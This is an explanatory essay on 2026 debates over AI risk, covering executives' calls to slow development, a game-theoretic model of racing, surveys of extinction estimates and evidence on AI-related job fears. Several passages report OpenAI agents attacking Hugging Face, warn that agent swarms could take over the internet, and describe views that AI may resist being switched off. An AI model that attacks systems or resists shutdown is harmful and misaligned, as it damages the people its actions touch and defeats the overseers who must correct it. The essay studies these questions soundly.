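Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026) quotes Amodei's worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. By September 2027 it should be clear whether AI agents have become that capable. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had argued more broadly that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that had gone, in four years, from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

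Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. Axios reports that Altman had earlier called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". That remark is unusual because it describes a feeling, while most statements by executives are judgements about risk.

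Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry slowdown. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, reports his argument that companies already have good reasons to be careful, because customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm their systems cause. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg seems to worry more about who controls AI. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) prints in full, he called "the right balance of power" the key to a good future. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also saw no need for a slowdown, arguing that people build AI systems and can therefore control them (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over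 Safety Concerns* (2026)).

The Muse delay doesn't fully address the concerns of the people who signed the July statement. Customers and courts can punish a company for what it releases, but a company could use AI to design better AI for months without releasing anything. Zuckerberg replies that Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to the race to build better AI with AI. Outsiders would need some way to check that commitment and similar ones from other companies.

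### Fear of a rival

If the heads of AI companies want to slow down, they could, but they usually say they don't because they also fear their competitors. The July signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure". Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all the companies slowed down, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat.

Suppose Maya runs an AI laboratory and has one rival. She counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 points and being overtaken as a loss of 15. If both laboratories race, she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so her expected loss is 100 points. If she alone slows down, the chance falls only to 9%, because her rival keeps going. She then expects to lose 90 points from the risk of catastrophe and 15 from being overtaken, or 105 in total. If both slowed down, the chance would be 3% and her expected loss 30 points. Maya is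 very afraid of AI, but she still builds it as fast as she can, because slowing down alone would reduce the risk too little to make up for being overtaken.

Maya is in what game theorists call an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if the other slows down. But if Maya's rival slowed down and she didn't, the chance of catastrophe would still be 9%, so she would rather slow down too, unless getting ahead were worth more than 60 points to her. An assurance game is easier to solve, because both sides will slow down if each is confident that the other will.

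Some of the July signatories seem to think they are in this position. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the laboratories see that the others also want to slow down. But if a leader cared more about winning than Maya does, they would have a reason to cheat, and an agreement would also need penalties.

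Fear of AI can be a reason to build faster if a leader thinks her rival is reckless. Suppose slowing down would let a careless competitor take the lead and raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12%. The more the leader feared a catastrophe, the more reason she would have to race. Anthropic raised this problem in June, writing that slowing AI down would probably be good but could leave everyone less safe if it simply let "the least cautious actors" catch up (BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026)).

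The same reasoning applies to countries. In January, according to Semafor, Amodei argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In his July comment, Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, said he feared that an arms race with China would lead people to take "terribly excessive safety risks".

The people giving these explanations are building AI, and someone who simply wanted to win could say the same things. Companies also seem able to show some restraint despite competition. Besides Meta's delay, OpenAI paused training its newest model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. These pauses show that a company can withstand a delay of weeks or months, but not necessarily one of years.

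### Whether the warnings are sincere

Critics attribute the warnings to business interests. The investor David Sacks told AI companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and said that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Huang accused the laboratories of stressing security because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's request for exemptions from competition law that would let the leading laboratories coordinate, calling it "a cartel by any other name". Quartz had described an earlier essay by Amodei as partly "a positioning statement".

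Amodei has called the accusation that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie". Lawfare, a website about law and national security, points out that he has repeatedly said regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. That is a good reply to the charge that he wants rules only big companies can afford to follow. It doesn't answer Gomez, because an agreement among the leading companies to limit their progress could protect their position even if small companies faced no new rules. Altman's position is less open to that objection, since he said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work on safety standards.

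Leaders' sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than their written statements. Zee News reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of "everything happening with safety". That could be a real sacrifice or ordinary caution, since investors might not pay a good price just after a company's agents had attacked another firm. A leader who secretly built a shelter would be more convincing in one way, because a secret shelter can't help win customers or favourable rules.

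The critics have commercial interests too. Nvidia would sell fewer chips to AI companies in a slowdown, and Cohere competes with some of the companies that Gomez calls a cartel. A commercial motive also doesn't make a warning false, since a company can profit from a real danger. And self-interest poorly explains why some people have spoken out. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, left the AI industry when he resigned in September.

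## How likely the public, experts and forecasters think extinction is

When Jacob Coxon resigned, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). "Could" can mean anything from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty, and people who have studied the question have given estimates close to both. These estimates are hard to compare because each depends on the harm it covers, the deadline and any conditions.

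Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, or by about September 2036. The newspaper's summary changed this to "this decade", which is less than half as long. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

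Irving was one of 12 current and former laboratory employees interviewed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he considered absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the organisers found people through their own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. An average of these estimates would mostly depend on whom the interviewers knew.

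### Estimates from the public

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans and found a median estimate of 15% for the chance of extinction by 2100. It also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters from July 2023 in which 70% agreed with the same wording.

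People can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely. The most common answer Rethink Priorities received was about 1%. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gave that answer could reasonably call the risk a global priority. Agreement also doesn't match concern very closely. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, although young people were more likely than older people to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity.

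Most later polls have asked people to describe the risk in words rather than percentages. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In Politico's September 2026 poll, an average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The share who thought the risk very low or non-existent ranged from 22% to 33% across the countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language news report.

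These answers don't convert into probabilities, because respondents decide for themselves what "somewhat likely" means. If Americans asked for a percentage in 2025 had answered as they did in 2023, about half would have said 15% or higher. In that case, the 53% must include many people who call a risk of around 15% "somewhat likely". Opinion may also have become more pessimistic between 2023 and 2025, but nobody can tell from polls with different wording.

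### Estimates from AI researchers

The best-known estimates from researchers come from AI Impacts, which since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 researchers answered that version of the question, and their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%.

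The project published its newest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median doubled in about a year, while the mean rose by only two points. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. 51% of researchers answered 10% or above, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead. Researchers probably became somewhat more pessimistic, but much less than the doubling suggests.

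Researchers differ widely, which the mean doesn't show. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently the same one, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. As an invented example, ten answers spread this way might be 1, 1, 1, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 40 and 70 per cent. The most common answer is 1% and the median is 10%. The mean is 18.3%, although no answer falls between 10% and 20%. The two highest answers make up 60% of the total, and without them the mean would be about 9%.

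Researchers' answers also depend on the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,704 researchers to imagine that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is lower than the 16.2% from the other question, even though this question assumes extremely powerful AI, probably because respondents had to leave room for good outcomes, which the other question didn't mention.

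Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey frames its question about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. The difference between the mean answers, 9% and 16.2%, gives the critics some support, but both means are far above zero and the median was 5% under both framings.

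Only about 10% of the researchers the project contacted replied to the newest survey, and worried ones may have been more willing to. If researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, their true share would be 26% rather than 51%, which is still about a quarter of the field. A threefold difference also seems too large, since the invitations described a survey about progress in AI. The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the project drew its sample.

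None of these answers reflects the events of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed researchers in the first nine days of October, but only 103 replied. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that AI that can improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Cybernews did not ask for a probability of extinction, so its results don't show whether the 10% median has changed.

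### Estimates from forecasters

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast and for explaining their reasoning well.

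The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. The median in a parallel survey of 912 college graduates was reportedly 2% for 2100.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts, superforecasters and members of the public on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to estimate the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, according to its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The tournament had asked about a catastrophe of the same size, so the two sets of medians can be compared. The 2026 figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, which is a Greek version of a Bloomberg news article and omits the public's median.

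| AI kills at least 10% of people by | AI experts, 2022 | AI experts, 2026 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimate for 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters' in 2022 and about twice theirs in 2026. This doesn't show that experts became calmer, because the institute recruited the 2022 and 2026 experts separately. Those in the 2022 tournament may have been unusually worried. About 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

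The superforecasters' median estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, although only about half as much time remained until then. They gave these answers before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The 2026 figures are estimates of catastrophe, and they set an upper limit on estimates of extinction. Anyone who thinks AI has a 2.4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity should not give a higher chance of it killing everybody. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. If those proportions still held in 2026, the new medians for extinction by 2100 would be around 1.3% for experts and 0.4% for superforecasters. This is only a rough guess, because the medians come from different people.

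Superforecasters have earned some trust, but mostly by forecasting politics and economics over a year or two. They made at least one notable mistake about AI in 2022. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably cost about $60 million. The experts look better on that question, but it would be unfair to generalise from it, because a forecast of disaster by 2100 can't be proved wrong until then, whereas a forecast of slow progress can be within a year.

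### What happens when people answer in odds

The public's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked, as the tournament's organisers found when they tested different wordings. People who gave the chance of human extinction from any cause as a percentage had a median of 5%. In another version, people saw examples of low-probability events and answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000. Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

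The examples, the odds format, or both could have caused the drop. Someone who thinks extinction is barely possible will find 1% a natural answer on a percentage scale and may never consider 0.001%, whereas "1 in 100,000" is much easier to write. The examples of very rare events may also have suggested to respondents that the researchers expected a tiny number. The second answer is therefore not necessarily what people believe. Many probably had no number in mind and chose one that looked reasonable on the scale in front of them.

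The test concerned extinction from any cause, so it can't be used to correct the estimates about AI, but it gives reason to doubt some of them. Rethink Priorities asked for percentages, so its most common answer, about 1%, could mean "practically no chance". Its median of 15% might have been far lower if people had answered in odds, though nobody knows by how much. The same doubt applies to the reported 2% from college graduates if they also answered in percentages.

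AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, but their answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2098. Given this 56-year gap, their views on whether AI will cause human extinction may not be very firm.

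The tournament's forecasters were able to use very small probabilities, since the superforecasters gave one in a million for 2030. But their briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. This could have kept the experts' answers close to 5%, although it evidently had less effect on the superforecasters.

A twofold or threefold difference between surveys could easily come from their wording. The gap between 3% and 0.38% in the tournament is harder to explain this way, because both groups answered the same question with the same briefing.

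### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their disagreement. Field starts from two extreme estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe: 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but did not give their own probabilities.

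The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, and they tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may resist control and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. An expert who holds the first view has little reason to give a high estimate, however fast AI improves.

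About 77% of respondents, including many academics and people in industry, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the clusters don't divide people by whether they care about catastrophe. Still, 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains much of the scepticism. About 63% of the experts had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% believed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

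I doubt that familiarity explains as much as Field thinks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worried people may also be more likely to read about safety or work on it, so the worry could come before the knowledge. Field gave participants a short passage to read, and even a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell hardly changed their answers. That part was completed by 87 people, so the study could have missed a small effect, but if scepticism mainly came from a lack of information, the passage should have changed more answers.

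Participants in the tournament had months to change each other's minds, but the groups' forecasts were still far apart at the end, partly for practical reasons. There were 59 questions to discuss, and one superforecaster recalled that the discussions became much less useful after a couple of weeks, though they went on for nearly three months. Another participant said that only about a third of the group took part in the discussion. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

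But the disagreement was also about AI itself. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement that had ended in disappointment. The superforecaster who complained about the long discussions guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. All of this was before ChatGPT came out.

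If the superforecasters had only doubted the speed of progress, they should have moved close to the experts once they assumed fast progress. They moved only part of the way. Asked to assume that AI would match or transform human work by 2070, they raised their estimate of extinction from 0.225% to 1%, still a third of the experts' 3%. (The 0.225% comes from a separate question, which is why it differs from 0.38%.)

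The 2026 panel provides further evidence that expectations about the speed of AI progress don't fully explain the two groups' disagreement about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expects AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030, yet the superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2100 was half as likely as the experts did. They may doubt that skill at software leads to the ability or the motive to kill people. Insider.gr quotes one of the less worried forecasters, who thought that deaths on such a scale would most likely involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

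The Forecasting Research Institute later held a smaller, more focused debate, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, among 22 people it chose because they disagreed. The concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, so new evidence would have to be very strong to bring the groups together. Both the optimists and the pessimists on the 2026 panel, however, thought the risk would be much lower if AI capabilities advanced more slowly, and both roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress.

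### How a talk changed people's estimates

People without settled views are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public Harvard University event on 11 March 2026, before and after Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

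Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares use the middle of each range to report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. As in the survey of researchers, the median exaggerates the change because it can only jump from one range to the next.

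Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to show that experts became less worried, but the result fits Field's finding that experts hardly responded to a short text.

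The estimates are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. People who attend a talk with that title are probably already interested in the danger, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors. The lowest answer on the scale was "under 5%", which the analysis counted as 2.5%, even for someone who thought the chance was 1 in 15 million. The changes between the two surveys are more informative than the estimates themselves, although nobody checked whether they lasted beyond that evening.

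### Whether the public is more alarmed than experts

| Date | Who answered | Harm and deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| June 2023 | 2,407 American adults | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
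| December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 10% | 18.2% |
| March 2026 | 89 people before a talk | Extinction or severe disempowerment if companies proceed unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The two surveys from 2023 allow the closest comparison between the public and researchers, because both asked for percentages. The public's median was three times the researchers' median. If the two groups had held the same views, the researchers' median should have been higher, because they could also count disempowerment and had no deadline. On this evidence, ordinary Americans give higher estimates than typical AI researchers, and far higher ones than superforecasters.

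But the reported median of 2% for college graduates is below the AI experts' 3%. Education, the year of the survey and the way each survey recruited people could all explain part of the difference between 2% and 15%. If two samples of the public can differ that much, a threefold gap between the public and researchers is not very reliable. The public's median of 15% is also well within the ordinary range of researchers' answers, a quarter of which are 25% or more. Some of the people who work on safety at the leading laboratories, such as Irving, seem much more worried than the public.

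The public's estimates are higher even though it seems to expect slower progress. On the 2026 panel, the public's median date for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. This combination suggests that the public's estimates reflect a general distrust of AI more than a view about how the technology will develop.

Extinction is not the main concern of most people in either group. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers cited by Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information such as deepfakes, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

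The evidence that the public is more alarmed than experts is much stronger for everyday uses of AI than for extinction. In Pew's surveys, the public was over three times as likely as experts to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and neither group had to put a number on a vague belief.

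## How workers judge the danger to their own jobs

Fears about jobs are easier to check than fears of extinction because job losses show up in payrolls and official surveys within months. Economists can compare what workers expect AI to do to their jobs with what has happened so far.

### A one-in-five chance on average

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 Americans in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request) within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among those who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

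Answers varied widely within both groups. Among non-users, 53% put the risk of losing their job below 5%. If those people answered 2% on average, the other 47% must have averaged about 36% for the group's average to be 18%. Among users, 40% put the risk below 5% and 10% put it above 50%.

The comparison between users and non-users is less reliable than the survey's size suggests. Hartley and colleagues didn't ask about job loss in the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. The March 2026 wave was the only one in which they asked everyone who had heard of generative AI. The 18% for non-users therefore comes from a single wave, while the 25% for users may include answers from a year earlier, when workers were probably less worried. The respondents also came from Dynata's opt-in panel, so they may not be typical of all workers.

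To put the 20% in context, Hartley and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13%. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 24% (1 − 0.87²), so AI alone would account for most of it. That seems too much for one new cause. Answering in percentages may have inflated the estimates, as it seems to do when people estimate the risk of extinction.

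Hartley and colleagues also write that workers' 20% estimate for AI slightly exceeds the actual rate of job loss from all causes over two years. But the 16% rate they report is for one year. Two years at that rate would come to about 29%, so workers' estimates for AI are high but still below the rate from all causes.

### What has happened to jobs

Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with events using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after the release of ChatGPT, job adverts fell by 12% for office clerks and by 9% for roofers. Something that affected the whole economy, such as higher interest rates, may have reduced both. Only the extra three percentage points for clerks could be the effect of AI, and only if adverts for the two occupations would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

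The actual test used 85 groups of occupations. Each had an exposure score, which measures how far language models could halve the time its tasks take without lowering the quality. The equation was:

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after November 2022) + error

The occupation effect removes lasting differences between occupations, and the month effect removes anything that affects all of them at once. β then measures the extra change in more exposed occupations after ChatGPT came out.

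Hartley and colleagues converted exposure to AI into the share of workers they would expect to use it. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, job adverts fell by a further 2.7% and workers' monthly chance of becoming unemployed rose by a further 0.14 percentage points, but neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out". That is too strong, partly because the test could have missed a sizeable effect. Its margin of error allows for an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the monthly chance of becoming unemployed, which is normally about 1.1%. Over two years, an increase of that size would amount to nearly nine extra job losses per 100 workers.

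The workers' predictions also cover a later period than the data. Workers who answered in March 2026 were predicting what would happen by March 2028, but the data on job adverts end in February 2025 and the data on unemployment in November 2025. Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers are correctly forecasting job losses that haven't happened yet.

One version of the test, which used an exposure score from Anthropic, did find a significant effect. Ten points more predicted use was associated with 11% fewer job adverts. Hartley and colleagues discount this result because Anthropic bases its score largely on actual AI use, and companies that already need to cut costs may be the keenest to adopt AI. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the difference.

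Payroll records show clearer signs of trouble, but only for young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%.

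The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. This largely reconciles the two studies, because a count of layoffs leaves out graduates whom nobody hired. Fewer openings for graduates should mean fewer job adverts, but people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workers in the payroll sample, so the drop could be hard to see in a total for all ages.

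Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Several of their own checks give reason for caution:

- When they allow for how many people in each occupation have a degree, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 points to 9.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although by November 2022 they had only returned to their old position, and they have kept falling since.
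- In a large government survey covering 2022 to 2024, the difference was 2.2 points, which could be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data.

Lambert and Schindler attribute much of the pattern to remote work, but allowing for remote work makes little difference in the payroll data. The best evidence that AI plays a part is that job losses are concentrated in occupations where people use it mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

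### Why heavier users are more afraid

People who use AI more at work see a greater danger to their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that workers' estimates of this danger were 3.2 percentage points higher for each additional ten hours of AI use a week. They compared workers in the same broad occupational group and controlled for age, gender, race and education.

Their explanation is that people learn what AI can do by using it. A programmer who watches it write working code can see that it does a central part of her job, whereas someone who uses it to tidy emails may see it as a helpful tool. The survey results partly fit this explanation. Among users whose fear was above the median, 17% used AI for programming and 34% for writing, compared with 13% and 48% among less fearful users.

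But other explanations would produce the same pattern. Workers who already fear for their jobs may use AI more in order to keep up. Companies that push their staff to use AI may also be planning to cut jobs, so workers could be reacting to their managers rather than to the software. The occupational groups are also broad. "Computer and mathematical" includes jobs that differ a great deal in how much of the work AI can do, and the people whose work is easiest to replace may both use AI most and have the most to fear.

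Careless answers could also contribute to the link between heavy use and fear of job loss. People typed in their weekly hours and their probability of losing their job, so anyone who entered large numbers without thinking would look like a frightened heavy user. People who ticked tasks carelessly would make common uses look rarer and rare uses look more common. The fearful group shows this pattern. It reports less writing than the rest but more "equipment maintenance" (9.6% against 5.2%), which is an odd task for a chatbot. The survey included attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole relationship, but it could exaggerate it.

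*Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, suggests that seeing what AI can do does not necessarily make workers afraid for their jobs. Workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive tended to hand over more of their tasks to it, yet only about 6% of them were worried about losing their job to it. The figure was the same for workers who strongly disagreed, most of whom had handed over no tasks. Workers in the middle were the most worried, at 21%.

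Perhaps people worry most when AI does part of their work but they gain little from it, but the evidence is limited. The survey covered about 1,300 people, and the group with the largest productivity gains made up 6% of those who worked and had some contact with AI. That group had fewer than 80 people, so an estimate of 6% within it represents five people at most.

### How the question changes the number

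Depending on the survey, anywhere from 6% to 53% of Americans seem to fear that AI will take a job.

| Date | Question | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" | Workers | Just over 10% agreed | Boston Fed |
| March 2026 | Probability of losing their job to generative AI within two years | Workers who had heard of generative AI | 20% on average | Hartley and colleagues |
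| June 2026 | Whether they worry that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work | All adults | 53% worried | Reuters/Ipsos |
| June 2026 | How AI will affect their own job | Employed people | 6% chose "AI will replace my job" | Ipsos |

The 53% comes from a poll of 4,531 adults, in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The 6% comes from Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), which asked 1,309 employed people to each pick one of five statements. Ipsos ran both polls within about a week of each other, so a change in public mood can't explain the difference.

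All four results could come from workers with much the same opinions. Suppose ten workers put their chance of losing their job to AI at 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 20, 34, 50 and 80%. Their mean estimate is 20%, and half of them give an estimate below 5%. Only the last worker, 10% of the group, is likely to say that AI "will" replace her. But if a pollster asks whether they worry that AI *could* put them out of work, the five who answered 10% or more, half the group, might all say yes.

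The Boston Fed counted people as worried only if they chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of agreement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 37% said they did not worry at all and 10% were unsure or gave no answer, so the 53% probably includes people who worry only slightly. Asking about the whole household also raises the figure, but not by enough to explain the 53%. If 10% of workers were worried and every household had two workers who worried independently, 19% of households would contain a worried worker.

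Workers are far more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. In the Boston Fed's survey, 60% expected AI to cause layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their own industry. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of adults expect fewer jobs in the country. People can give these answers and still feel safe. If an industry lays off 5% of its workers, everyone in it can correctly predict layoffs, and 95% will keep their jobs.

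Fear also doesn't seem to be concentrated where the evidence of harm is strongest. In the payroll data, only young workers have clearly fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, but Reuters reports that worry was spread fairly evenly across age, gender and education. This may be partly because the question covered the household, so a 55-year-old parent could have been worrying about a daughter who can't find her first job. The gap between parties was larger, with 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried.

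### Forecasts that barely changed people's minds

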